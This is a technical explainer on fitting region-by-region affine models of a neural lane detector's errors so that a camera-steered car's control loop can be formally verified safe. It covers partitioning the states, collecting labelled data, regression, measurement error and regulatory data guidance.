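# Piecewise affine approximations of neural perception, fitted to labelled data for safety verification

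## The control loop and the simplified model of its perception

Piecewise affine approximation of neural perception is a technique for proving that a vehicle that steers by camera is safe. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proof that a system never enters a dangerous state. A test drive can only show that the system stayed safe on that drive. Formal verification works well on a short steering program and a car's equations of motion, but badly on the neural network that turns each camera image into a few numbers for steering. The technique therefore replaces the network in the proof with a much simpler model, which divides the vehicle's possible situations into regions. In each region, an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) uses the correct values of these numbers to predict the network's output, and a margin around the prediction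 allows for error.

The method comes from a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that wanted a human-readable model to stand in for perception. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues described it in a 2021 preprint, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, and Hsieh, Li and colleagues published a revised version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, in 2022. Both versions cite a white paper by Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu that had already proposed the general idea of a stand-in for perception, and work by Katz and colleagues, who trained a smaller network to replace the camera and perception together.

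### A lane-keeping car

The main example in both papers is a small electric vehicle, the Polaris GEM e2, which drives down a straight lane at a constant 2.8 m/s in a robot simulator called Gazebo. Its control loop is a chain of four functions. The camera s makes an image from the state x, meaning the physical situation of the car, and the environment e, meaning whatever else changes the image, such as light, road surface or the style of the lane markings. The perception system h turns the image into a percept z. Here the percept is a pair of numbers: the distance d from the lane centre and the heading error ψ, the angle between the car's heading and the lane. From the percept the controller g computes a steering angle, and the dynamics f give the next state:

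x′ = f(x, g(h(s(x, e))))

One pass through the loop takes 0.1 seconds. A run of the system is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state in one environment.

The state consists of three numbers: the position q of the middle of the front axle along the road, its position y across the road (zero at the lane centre), and the heading θ. For f, Hsieh and colleagues use the kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. With speed v, steering angle δ, wheelbase L = 1.75 m and time step Δt = 0.1 s, it reads:

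q′ = q + v · cos(θ + δ) · Δt

y′ = y + v · sin(θ + δ) · Δt

θ′ = θ + v · (sin δ / L) · Δt

The steering rule g is the Stanley controller, which a team at Stanford University devised for off-road racing:

δ = ψ + arctan(K · d / v), cut off at ±0.61 radians (about 35°)

The first term turns the wheels parallel to the lane. The second adds a correction towards the centre that grows with the distance from it, at a rate set by the constant K = 0.45.

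The correct value of the percept, the ground truth z* = m*(x), follows from geometry alone. With the signs in these equations, d* = −y and ψ* = −θ. When the ground truth is put into the steering rule, θ cancels, and the front axle moves towards the lane centre at an angle of arctan(K · d* / v). This angle is about 9° for a car 1 m off centre and less than 1° for a car 10 cm off. An error in the perceived heading adds to it degree for degree. So with a 5° heading error that steers the car away from the centre, a car 1 m off centre still moves inwards, but a car 10 cm off centre moves outwards. The tolerable error therefore depends on where the car is, which is the main reason for treating the states region by region.

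The lane is 4 m wide, and the unsafe set U contains every state with |y| > 2 m. This definition is lenient because y is the position of the middle of the axle, so the outer wheels cross the line well before the car counts as unsafe.

Proofs about such loops usually use an invariant, a set I of states that the system never leaves once inside. If I contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, the car is safe for as long as it drives. To prove that I is an invariant, it is enough to show that a single step from any state in I ends in I, without following whole runs. Hsieh and colleagues derive a simple invariant by hand for the car with perfect perception. It consists of the states whose ground truth (d*, ψ*), taken as a vector in metres and radians, has length at most 1.27. The starting states in their study reach 1.2 m off centre and 15° of heading, which gives a length of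 at most 1.23, so they all lie in the set. No state in the set is more than 1.27 m from the centre, so none is unsafe.

### Why the proof leaves the network out

Perfect perception is exactly what the real car lacks. Its percepts come from LaneNet, a published lane detector that takes colour images of 512 × 256 pixels. Two 18-layer subnetworks pick out the pixels of the lane markings and sort them by lane, then ordinary code fits a curve to each lane and converts the result to a bird's-eye view, from which d and ψ follow. (The function h covers all of this; "the network" is shorthand.)

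Verifying LaneNet directly would first require a statement of what it should do. An image of that size is a list of 393,216 colour values, and the statement would have to specify which of these lists show a lane whose centre is half a metre to the left. Nobody can write such a rule, and a rule that did this could largely replace the neural network. The requirement on the car as a whole is much simpler to state: |y| ≤ 2. Hsieh and colleagues give this contrast as their first argument for working at the level of the whole system.

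The camera is a second obstacle, because no formula gives the image for a state and an environment. Hsieh and colleagues therefore conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything about s mathematically. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that several other groups have put a substitute inside the verification loop because they also lack an analytical camera model.

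Existing verification tools for neural networks mostly check a local property, namely whether the output stays correct when the pixels of one given image change by a small permitted amount. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures their performance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a round with eight teams and call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, say the same a year later, though some results have become impressive. The table gives the best result by any one tool on the 2026 image benchmarks that most resemble the input from a driving camera.

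| Benchmark | Network | Property to prove | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier, 138 million parameters, 150,528 input values | Label survives small changes to one or more pixels of a given image | 18 of 18 proved |
| YOLO | Object detector with a much reduced core, 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved |
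| MetaRoom | Classifiers with 4 or 6 convolutional layers, 32 × 56 pixels | Label survives a camera movement of around 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted |
| Traffic signs | Classifiers with two-valued weights, up to 64 × 64 pixels | Label survives small pixel changes | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |

A network's size alone no longer rules out verifying it. LaneNet has 2.6 times as many input values as VGGNet16, a gap that verification tools might close. The properties to be verified are the larger problem. The car moves 28 cm in one step of the loop, about 28,000 times as far as the camera moves in MetaRoom, and a safety proof has to cover the images from every position in the lane in every light, including images that nobody has taken.

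LinearizeNN, another benchmark from 2026, is closely related to the method of Hsieh and colleagues. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and the tools had to decide, region by region, whether the steering output stays within a fixed margin of a linear model. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, and in 59 of them the output stayed within the margin. This was feasible because the benchmark replaces the camera with an image generator, itself a neural network, that draws the taxiway from two numbers for the state and two for the environment. The tools therefore search four dimensions instead of hundreds of thousands. The proofs cover only the generated images, so whether they hold for the real taxiway depends on how accurately the images depict it.

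Proofs about a complete control loop with a camera are rarer than proofs about networks in isolation, and *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) still finds few studies that take camera images directly. In 2022, the largest images in any closed-loop proof that Hsieh's group knew of were black and white and measured 16 × 16 pixels. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) represents the current state of research and describes the vision-based case as largely open. Its method also replaces the camera with an image generator. On an emergency-braking benchmark with greyscale images, it determined whether each starting state was safe, while the best earlier method left 38% of them undecided. On the colour version, it did so for over 80% of starting states.

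Akinwande and colleagues list the piecewise affine approach among several substitutes that, they argue, either miss much of the variation in camera images or are too hard to verify in a closed loop. The second objection does not apply to the affine model, which is designed to be easy to verify. The first is harder to dismiss, because the model produces no images and captures the variation in camera images only if its margins are wide enough to contain the network's outputs for them. But an image generator can also miss variation, one stage earlier, in the images themselves, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the generator is faithful.

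### A set of percepts in place of the network

The substitute in Hsieh's method is a function M that assigns to each state a set of percepts. In the loop with M, the controller may receive any percept in M(x), so a state can have many possible next states:

x′ ∈ { f(x, g(z)) : z ∈ M(x) }

M is an abstraction of the perception system if the real percept always lies in the set:

h(s(x, e)) ∈ M(x) for every state x and every environment e

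The safety argument depends on this property, called coverage, because it means that if the simple loop is safe, the real one is too. In any real run x₀, x₁, x₂, … in an environment e, the real percept h(s(xₜ, e)) lies in M(xₜ) at each time t, so the real next state is one that the loop with M allows. Every real run is therefore also a run of the loop with M, so if no run of the loop with M reaches U, no real run does.

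M does not depend on the environment e, so the proof still holds if the light changes during a run, even though the original set-up keeps e fixed. M also only needs to cover the percepts for states in the invariant I. If it does, and M preserves I, meaning that f(x, g(z)) lies in I for every state x in I and every percept z in M(x), then a real car that starts in I stays in I, whatever the network outputs for other states.

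Coverage must hold without exception. If a single percept falls outside M(x), for one state in one kind of light, the safety argument no longer holds. This fits a little awkwardly with another reason Hsieh and colleagues give for analysing the whole system, which is that a vehicle can recover from an occasional misreading that would count as a failure of the network on its own. They are probably right about vehicles, but the definition allows for such misreadings only when they fall inside M(x).

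Coverage alone is also easy to achieve in two ways that are no use for verification. The first is to use the network itself as M, so that M(x) contains exactly the percepts that h produces for x across all environments. (In the 2021 version, M also takes e as an input, so the set contains only the network's own output.) Coverage then holds by definition, but the proof is as hard as before. The second is to let M(x) contain every conceivable percept. This M is simple and guarantees coverage, but it lets the controller receive wildly wrong percepts at every step. With the constants above, a car that starts in the middle of the lane, pointing straight ahead, can receive a huge heading error nine times in a row, steer at full lock each time and be more than 2 m off centre after 0.9 seconds. The loop with this M therefore cannot be proved safe.

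### Three aims and a template

A useful M lies somewhere between, and Hsieh and colleagues set three aims for it. It should be safe, meaning that the loop with M provably never reaches U. It should be intelligible to the system's designers. It should also be precise, meaning close to the real perception system, which they measure as the share of the network's outputs that fall inside M.

These aims conflict. Small sets make safety easy to prove but exclude many of the network's outputs. A model with more and smaller regions matches the network more closely but takes longer to read. Intelligibility is the only aim that the studies do not test, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that a firm claim about it would need experiments with users.

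To meet the three aims together, Hsieh and colleagues fix the form of M in advance. They divide the invariant I into regions X₁, …, X_N, and for a state x in region X_i they set:

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A_i z* + b_i)‖ ≤ r_i }, where z* = m*(x)

The model takes the correct percept z*, applies the region's affine map to get the percept that the network typically outputs there, and allows any percept within the radius r_i of that point. If the network were right on average, A_i would be the identity matrix and b_i would be zero. For the car, A_i has four entries and b_i has two, so each region needs seven numbers including the radius. The model has no variable for the environment, so the map includes the environment's average effect and the radius has to cover the remaining variation.

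The method is distinctive in deriving the map and the radius from different sources. The map is fitted by linear regression on pairs of true and perceived values. The safety requirement determines the radius, which is as large as possible without admitting a percept that would steer the car out of I. Setting the radius this way makes the model safe whatever the network does, but it also means that the model is not guaranteed to cover the network's actual behaviour. The 2021 preprint calls M an abstraction. In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues renamed it an approximate abstraction and added a footnote saying that they cannot guarantee coverage.

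The complete procedure runs as follows:

1. Find an invariant I for the loop with perfect perception, with all starting states inside it and all unsafe states outside.
2. Divide I into regions.
3. Collect images for each region together with the true state, and run the perception system on them to get pairs of ground truth z* and percept z.
4. Fit A_i and b_i to the pairs from each region by linear regression.
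5. For each region, have an optimisation program find the smallest distance between the map's prediction and a percept that would take the car out of I, and set r_i just below it.
6. Put M into the actual code of the controller, together with the equations of motion, and confirm the invariant with CBMC, a tool that checks programs written in C.
7. Run the perception system on a separate set of test images and count, region by region, how often the percept falls inside M(x).

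## Dividing the states into regions and collecting labelled pairs

Before fitting the model, the analyst must choose the boundaries between regions and the images that will supply the pairs of true and perceived values. Both choices affect how closely the model can approximate the network, and the number of regions largely determines how many images the fitting requires.

### Which variables to divide

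Hsieh and colleagues divide only two of the car's three state variables, the offset y and the heading θ. They leave the position q along the road whole, because the lane runs parallel to it and dividing it "does not produce interesting results". This is sound on a straight road, where neither the ground truth nor the equations for y′ and θ′ contain q, so the car's safety does not depend on how far along the road it is. The image may still depend on q, for instance through a shadow or a side road. In effect, q becomes part of the environment, so the images should come from many positions and the radius has to be large enough to cover the differences between them. This approach would fail for an aircraft approaching a runway, because the runway grows in the image as the aircraft gets closer.

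A more general guide is to divide the states by the variables that the perception error depends on. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, does this for drones that fly in formation. Each drone estimates its neighbour's position by matching features between two photographs of the ground, one from each drone. The neighbour's relative position in the plane has two dimensions, but Hsieh divides only one of them, distance, and sets a constant upper limit on the error in each interval. In simulation, the largest errors grew with distance and rose sharply beyond about 14 m, where the two photographs share too little ground to yield the eight matched features that the calculation needs.

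The range to divide must also be chosen. For the car, the grid spans ±1.2 m and ±15°, the same offsets and headings as the starting states. The definition of M requires regions that cover the whole invariant, but this grid does not cover all of the one derived by hand in the previous section. For example, that invariant contains a car half a metre off centre with a heading of 30°, a state that lies in no region and so has no map. With perfect perception, a car that starts inside the grid stays there, but a percept that M allows can take it out. A tighter invariant would be a better remedy than a larger grid. Covering the whole invariant with cells of 0.3 m by 3° would take more than 320 regions instead of 80, some of them for headings of up to 73°, at which a forward-facing camera may not see the lane at all.

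### How finely to divide them

Hsieh and colleagues compare grids of 8×5, 8×10 and 8×20 cells. All three divide the offset into eight strips of 0.3 m, but they divide the heading into steps of 6°, 3° and 1.5° respectively. The 8×10 grid is the most balanced because the two sides of its cells affect the steering angle about equally. Under the steering rule, 0.3 m of offset changes the angle by just under 3°, almost exactly as much as 3° of heading does.

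With a finer grid, the affine maps follow the network more closely, since a short piece of a curve is nearly straight, but every region needs its own images. Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 images per region to fit the maps in 2021, and gave the same minimum for test images in 2022. The table uses 300 images per region for both sets and also includes the finest grid from their second case study, a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

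| Partition | Size of a region | Regions | Images for one set | Images for fitting and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 8×5 | 0.3 m by 6° | 40 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Car, 8×10 | 0.3 m by 3° | 80 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| Car, 8×20 | 0.3 m by 1.5° | 160 | 48,000 | 96,000 |
| Car, four quadrants by eight error levels | Varies | 32 | 9,600 | 19,200 |
| Farm robot, 20×20 | 2.3 cm by 3° | 400 | 120,000 | 240,000 |

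These numbers are modest for a simulator. The three car grids are also nested, so 48,000 images collected for the finest grid could be reused for the coarser ones, giving them 600 and 1,200 images per cell.

Each added state variable multiplies the number of regions, and so the number of labelled images needed. Ten steps each for offset and heading make 100 regions and require 30,000 images per set. If the car's speed and the road's curvature could also vary, ten steps for each would raise this to 10,000 regions and 3 million images per set.

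Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this growth and try a different kind of partition. They reduce the offset and heading to one number, the tracking error, which is the length of the vector (d*, ψ*) after some rescaling. They divide the tracking error into eight levels, which form nested bands around the centred, aligned state. They then split each band into four by the signs of the offset and heading, which gives 32 regions. The bands are diamonds, ellipses or rectangles, depending on the measure of length, and Hsieh and colleagues test all three.

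The number of levels can stay at eight however many variables there are. The number of sign combinations still doubles with each variable, so four variables would need 128 regions and 38,400 images, still far fewer than 3 million. However, each region contains very different states. A quarter of an outer band ranges from a car that is far off centre and parallel to the lane to a car that is in the centre and points well away from the lane, and a single affine map has to fit both.

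Cells in a grid need not be the same size either. Hsieh and colleagues suggest smaller ones near the lane centre, and later methods choose the regions by optimisation. Hsieh's dissertation also suggests using symmetry. If the car and its controller behave the same way on the left as on the right, the model could be made to do so too. Pooling mirrored states would halve the number of images, but it is risky for perception because the scene is rarely symmetrical. A car in the right-hand lane has traffic on one side and a verge on the other, and the network's errors may well differ between the two lane edges. A symmetrical map would average out this difference, so the radius would have to be larger to cover it.

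### From a state to a labelled pair

In the simulator a pair arises in five steps:

1. Pick a region, then draw a state (q, y, θ) at random within it and an environment at random from the list.
2. Put the simulated car in that state and that environment, and take a picture with its camera.
3. Compute the ground truth from the state. A car 1 m to the left of the centre (y = 1) with a heading of 13° has z* = (−1 m, −13°).
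4. Run the perception system on the picture to get the percept z, say (−0.9 m, −11°).
5. Store z* and z with the region's other pairs.

The regression needs only these four numbers, so the image is no longer needed. The car does not have to drive between samples, because LaneNet reads one image at a time and each pair is a snapshot. If a perception system smoothed its output over several frames, its percept would also depend on where the car had just been, and snapshots would misrepresent it.

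The simulator records the exact state for each image and can produce any state on demand. In ordinary driving, a car that keeps its lane well spends nearly all its time near the centre, so a recording would fill the middle cells many times over and leave the cell at 1.2 m and 15° almost empty. Filling that cell on a real road means repeatedly steering a car towards the edge of the lane. The simulator's drawback is that its images are rendered. Pairs from Gazebo show how LaneNet responds to Gazebo's roads, but more simulated images cannot establish whether it responds the same way to real roads.

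Hsieh and colleagues note that the same procedure would work on the real vehicle at a higher cost, with GPS or another accurate sensor to supply the state. The sensor's error must be much smaller than the width of a cell. A half-metre error in position puts an image one or two cells away from the correct one, and errors in the ground truth also distort the slope of the fitted map. Converting a GPS position to an offset also requires a survey of the lane centre.

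The easiest source is a collection of images that already have labels, and Hsieh and colleagues mention both the data for testing a vision system and the data for training its network. The test data are better, provided that nobody used them to tune the network. Training adjusts a network until its errors on the training images are small, so its percepts on those images lie closer to the ground truth than they will on the road. A map fitted to the training images would be too close to perfect perception, and a test on them would find too many percepts inside M.

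The pairs that test M must be different from the pairs that fit it. Regression picks the map closest to the fitting pairs, so the error on those pairs tends to be too low. With 300 pairs per region the effect is small. Each coordinate of the percept takes three fitted numbers, so under the standard assumptions of linear regression, the average squared error on the fitting pairs is too low by 3/300, or 1%. With ten pairs it would be too low by 30%. The problem is worse with recorded video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If one goes into the fitting set and the other into the test set, M is in effect tested on data it was fitted to. Each drive must therefore go entirely into one set or the other.

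### Choosing the environments

For the car, Hsieh and colleagues combine straight roads of two, four and six lanes with day and dawn light. They sample the six combinations uniformly, so each supplies about 50 of a region's 300 images. The farm robot's five environments are corn fields at three stages of growth and tobacco fields at two. For the drones, they use three simulated landscapes and four densities of fog.

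These lists are short. The car's list omits rain, night, worn markings and bends, so the labelled pairs contain no information about these conditions and the finished safety argument cannot cover them.

The proportion of images from each environment matters as well as the list of environments, because each fitted map averages over the mixture. Suppose the network estimates headings correctly by day but 2° too far to the left at dawn. With equal shares of day and dawn, the fitted map is 1° off in both kinds of light. If dawn made up a tenth of the images, as it might in real driving, the map would be 0.2° off by day and 1.8° off at dawn. Equal shares suit a safety argument because they give rare conditions as much weight as common ones. To estimate how often the network's output will fall inside M on an actual road, it is better to use realistic shares.

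Sampling "uniformly" can mean sampling evenly by area or by distance. Hsieh samples 10,000 positions of one drone uniformly within 20 m of another. If these are spread evenly over the area of that circle, half of them lie more than 14 m away, where the estimates break down, and only about 625 lie within 5 m, where the drones are closest to colliding. Sampling evenly by distance would put 2,500 within 5 m.

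### What official guidance asks of the data

For cars, the main document on AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, and its framework includes the quality and completeness of data. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object detector.

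The guidance for aviation is more concrete. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to collect data that match the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is to work. It also asks them to keep separate sets for training, validation and testing, and to show that each is complete and representative.

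To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into boxes and counting the data points in each, a method that closely resembles the grid of Hsieh and colleagues. The lane study would cover the state variables well, since every cell has 300 images. But light and road type are also operating parameters, and including them turns the 80 cells of the middle grid into 480 boxes with about 50 images each. Each further condition multiplies the number of boxes again.

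Representativeness is harder to achieve, because EASA wants the data to be an independent sample from the right distribution. Sampling uniformly over cells gives that distribution only if the car is at the edge of the lane as often as in the middle. A developer could meet both demands by collecting evenly and then weighting the pairs by how common each condition is, but that requires reliable figures on real driving, and EASA calls the lack of such information one of the main difficulties. It also warns that checking simple parameters such as brightness may not be enough for images, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds. The errors it says to look for include wrong labels, a change of camera between development and operation, and reliance on a single source of data. A study that takes all its images from one simulator has the last of these problems, though EASA accepts synthetic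 images as a supplement to existing data.

These are objectives, and developers have to decide how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use. EASA is still developing the rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 it released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to more autonomous systems. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still lists the selection, labelling and representativeness of data among the topics authorities should ask developers about.

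According to Issue 02, if a test reveals a weakness and the developer changes the data or the model in response, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and the developer may need a new one. By the same logic, a developer who switches from the 8×10 grid to 8×20 because of its test results should test the new model on images that played no part in that decision. At 300 images per region, that means another 48,000 images.

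## Fitting an affine map in each region

Hsieh and colleagues plotted LaneNet's percepts from a range of regions and found that the average percept misses the ground truth. The size and direction of the error differ between regions. The affine map describes this shift.

### Least squares for one region

For the car, the map turns the true offset and heading error (d*, ψ*) into a prediction of the perceived ones (d, ψ):

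d ≈ a₁₁ d* + a₁₂ ψ* + b₁

ψ ≈ a₂₁ d* + a₂₂ ψ* + b₂

The slopes a₁₂ and a₂₁ in the matrix A allow for cross-effects, such as errors in the network's estimate of the offset when the car is at an angle. Each region needs six numbers, so the 80 regions of the middle grid need 480. A percept with five components, such as the position, yaw and pitch of a landing aircraft, would need 30 numbers per region.

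Least squares picks the A and b that minimise the sum of the squared distances between prediction and percept over the region's n pairs:

S(A, b) = Σ ‖z_k − A z*_k − b‖²

At the minimum, a small change in b leaves S unchanged, so the derivative with respect to b is zero:

Σ (z_k − A z*_k − b) = 0, which gives b = z̄ − A z̄*

The bars stand for averages over the region, so the fitted map takes the average ground truth exactly to the average percept. Now write u_k = z*_k − z̄* and v_k = z_k − z̄ for the deviations from these averages. The sum becomes Σ ‖v_k − A u_k‖², and setting its derivative with respect to A to zero gives the slopes:

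Σ (v_k − A u_k) u_kᵀ = 0, which gives A = (Σ v_k u_kᵀ) (Σ u_k u_kᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor measures how the percepts vary with the true values, and the second divides by how much the true values vary among themselves. The equations for d and ψ share no parameters, so the calculation is two separate regressions. Using degrees or radians for the heading therefore makes no difference to the predictions.

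The inverse exists only if the true values do not all lie on one line. In a rectangular cell with uniform sampling, offset and heading vary independently, so this is not a problem. In a quarter of a thin diamond-shaped band, the heading error falls as the offset rises, so the points lie close to a line and many pairs of slopes fit almost equally well. The fitted map can still predict well inside the band, but its individual slopes are unreliable.

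### A worked example

Take the strip on the right-hand side of the lane where the true offset runs from 0.9 to 1.2 m, and leave the heading aside. The map is then a straight line, z ≈ a z* + b. Suppose there are four images (all values in metres, or square metres for the products):

| True offset z* | Percept z | u | v | u² | u·v | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.015 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
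| 1.0 | 0.88 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.96 | +0.05 | +0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | +0.15 | +0.14 | 0.0225 | 0.021 | 1.06 | +0.02 |

The averages are 1.05 for the true offset and 0.94 for the percept. The products of the two variables' deviations from these averages sum to 0.040, and the squared deviations of the true offset sum to 0.050, so the slope is 0.040 / 0.050 = 0.8. The constant is 0.94 − 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.1, and the fitted line is 0.8 z* + 0.1.

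A residual is the percept minus the prediction, and here every residual is 2 cm in size. The percepts differ from the ground truth by 6 to 14 cm. A set centred on the line therefore needs a radius of only 2 cm to contain all four percepts, whereas a set centred on the ground truth would need 14 cm. No other line would allow a radius below 2 cm in this example. In general, the least-squares line may not give the smallest radius, because least squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals, not the largest residual.

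### What the fitted map estimates

Since the fitted map averages over the sampled environments, opposite errors cancel. Suppose the network estimates every offset 10 cm too high by day and 10 cm too low at dawn, and half the images come from each. The fitted line is z = z*, the same as for a perfect network, although every percept is wrong. Only the residuals, which all have a magnitude of 10 cm, show the errors.

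Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, found conditions that interact in this way. They used a flight simulator to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, and at 2 pm the reverse was true. The aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the image when the sun is out, caused the afternoon fluctuations, and they disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. The tests measured how well the aircraft kept to the centreline, not the sign of the network's errors, so it is unclear how far the errors would cancel in a regression.

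Averaging the residuals separately for each environment shows whether any environment shifts the percepts. The car has about 50 images per region and environment, and single percepts scatter by 10 cm, so each average is accurate to about 1.4 cm and a shift of 3 cm or more stands out.

Adding images from the same environments does not make up for having sampled few environments. If the network's average error varies by about 5 cm between kinds of road and lighting, an average over six kinds typically differs from the average over all kinds by 2 cm, whether there are 300 images or 30,000.

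One remedy is to fit the map to a narrower set of conditions. Li, Yang and colleagues automated this in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) for an aircraft that lands by camera. Their algorithm fits the centre of each set by ordinary regression and the radius by quantile regression, so that the set contains a chosen share of the percepts. If the safety proof then fails, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, drops the lighting conditions in which the percepts are furthest from the truth, and fits the model again. In one test, three rounds cut 80,000 samples to 71,215, and six rounds to 62,638.

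The conditions that the algorithm removed depend on both sun angle and ambient light, so a simple rule such as "too dark" does not describe them. At certain sun angles, perception failed in near-normal ambient light because glare hid the runway's features, but it worked in dimmer light, where the sun made up for the missing brightness. An engineer who set brightness limits by hand could easily have missed this. Removing these conditions improved the fit but reduced the operating domain.

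### Uncertain slopes

A narrow region gives a regression little to work with, because the true values hardly vary. The standard error of a slope, its typical error from chance alone, is

σ / (s √n)

where σ is the scatter of the percepts around the line, s the standard deviation of the true values and n the number of pairs. For values spread evenly over a width w, s is w/√12, or 0.087 m for the 0.3 m strip. With a scatter of 0.1 m and 300 pairs, the standard error is about 0.07. A true slope of 0.8 could thus easily come out as anything from 0.67 to 0.93.

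The predictions are much more reliable than the slope. Their standard error is 0.6 cm in the middle of the strip and 1.2 cm at its edges. An uncertain slope therefore matters mainly to someone who wants to learn about the network from the map, and less for the proof. This holds only if the pairs are spread across the region. If all 300 came from the inner third of the strip, as they might in a recording of ordinary driving, the standard error would be 0.2 for the slope and 5 cm for the prediction at the outer edge.

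Finer grids make the slopes less certain. Cells in the 8×20 grid are a quarter as wide in heading as those in the 8×5 grid, so with the same scatter and the same number of images per cell, their heading slopes are four times as uncertain. To match the precision of the 8×5 grid, each cell would need 16 times as many images, or 4,800, and the whole grid would need 768,000.

Statistical software reports the slope's standard error with the fit. Drawing many random samples from the region's pairs, with replacement, and refitting the map to each one also shows how much the slope varies, and this check needs fewer assumptions. If the plausible range for the slope includes both 0.7 and 1, the data cannot show whether the network underestimates changes in offset.

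More images or a wider region would help, and so would ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large slopes, weighted by κ, to the sum of squares. The usual penalty pulls slopes towards zero, the value for a network that gives the same percept wherever the car is. It makes more sense to penalise the slope's distance from 1, the value for perfect perception. In the four-point example with κ = 0.05, the usual penalty would halve the slope to 0.4, while penalising the distance from 1 would give a slope of 0.9.

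### Errors in the ground truth

Random errors in the percepts widen the scatter but do not bias the slope. Errors in the ground truth can flatten it. In the classical case, where the recorded value is the true one plus an independent random error, *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to correcting for measurement error, gives the factor by which the slope shrinks:

ρ = (variance of the true values) / (variance of the true values + variance of the error)

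The true offsets in the strip have a variance of 0.3²/12 = 0.0075 m². A GPS error with a standard deviation of 5 cm adds 0.0025 m², so ρ is 0.75 and the fit gives a slope of 0.6 when the true slope is 0.8. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the fitted slope drops to 0.34.

These figures apply if the car really was in the strip each time and the analyst keeps every pair. Recording drives across the whole lane and sorting the pairs into regions by their GPS labels is more natural and distorts the slope much less. *Does Timing Matter?* contrasts the classical case with Berkson error, in which the true value scatters around the recorded one. If the car covers the lane evenly, the error is of Berkson's kind, because the true offsets behind any given GPS reading lie evenly on both sides of it. The slope then stays correct on average, though the scatter grows. Even if the offsets follow a bell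 curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm, a 5 cm error lowers the slope only from 0.8 to 0.78. Sorting by label is therefore better, except near the limits of the recorded range.

The analyst can find the size of the error by comparing the labels with those from a second, equally accurate sensor. If the two sensors err independently, the error variance of each is half the variance of their difference. Repeated readings from a single GPS receiver are less useful, because its error drifts slowly and neighbouring readings share it. Once the error variance is known, the analyst can correct the slope in the classical case by dividing it by ρ. A constant error is harder to find. If a faulty survey makes every labelled offset 5 cm too large, the slope stays at 0.8 and the constant falls from 0.1 to 0.06, but the residuals do not change, so someone has to measure the lane again to find the error.

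### Outliers and separate clusters

On a road with several lanes, a lane detector might pick the wrong one. If a car is 1.2 m to the right of its own lane's centre, the centre of the next lane is 2.8 m to the car's right, so the percept would be −2.8 m instead of about 1.06 m. One such error among 300 images would lower the fitted slope from 0.8 to 0.54, because least squares gives large residuals so much weight.

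The analyst can easily find outliers by sorting the residuals by size and looking at the images behind the largest. Fitting the map again without these points shows how much they change it. A robust regression, for example one that minimises the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares, reduces their influence. The outliers must stay in the test set because they are real outputs of the network, and one of them can be enough to steer the car out of its lane.

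If the network confuses the lanes in half of the images, the percepts form two clusters, one near 1 m and one near −3 m. The fitted map then predicts about −1 m, which the network never outputs and which puts the car on the wrong side of the lane. A histogram of the residuals shows the two clusters as humps with a gap between them. If one kind of road or light accounts for the second cluster, the analyst can model it separately or exclude it from the operating domain. M could also contain two small sets for each state instead of a single large one. Neither version of M would make this car safe, because the steering rule turns the wheels about 26° outwards when the percept is −3 m. The network itself needs repair.

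### Curvature and jumps at the borders

The residuals in the four-point example have the signs +, −, −, +, the pattern that a straight line leaves when the true relation bends upwards. A parabola would pass through all four points. Four points are too few to establish curvature, but the same pattern across 300 would be clear evidence of it. NIST's *How can I detect non-constant variation across the data?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, recommends plotting the residuals against both the explanatory variables and the predictions. The plots also show whether the scatter is much wider at one end of the region than at the other. If it is, least squares still gives the right line on average, but a single radius will be too large where the scatter is narrow and too small where it is wide.

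Cutting the region in two helps with both problems. The error from curvature is proportional to the square of the region's width, so halving the width divides the error by four. But if each new region has as many images as the original, halving the width doubles the standard error of the slope. Adding a squared term to the regression would avoid the extra regions, but the map would no longer be affine and the later search for a safe radius would be harder.

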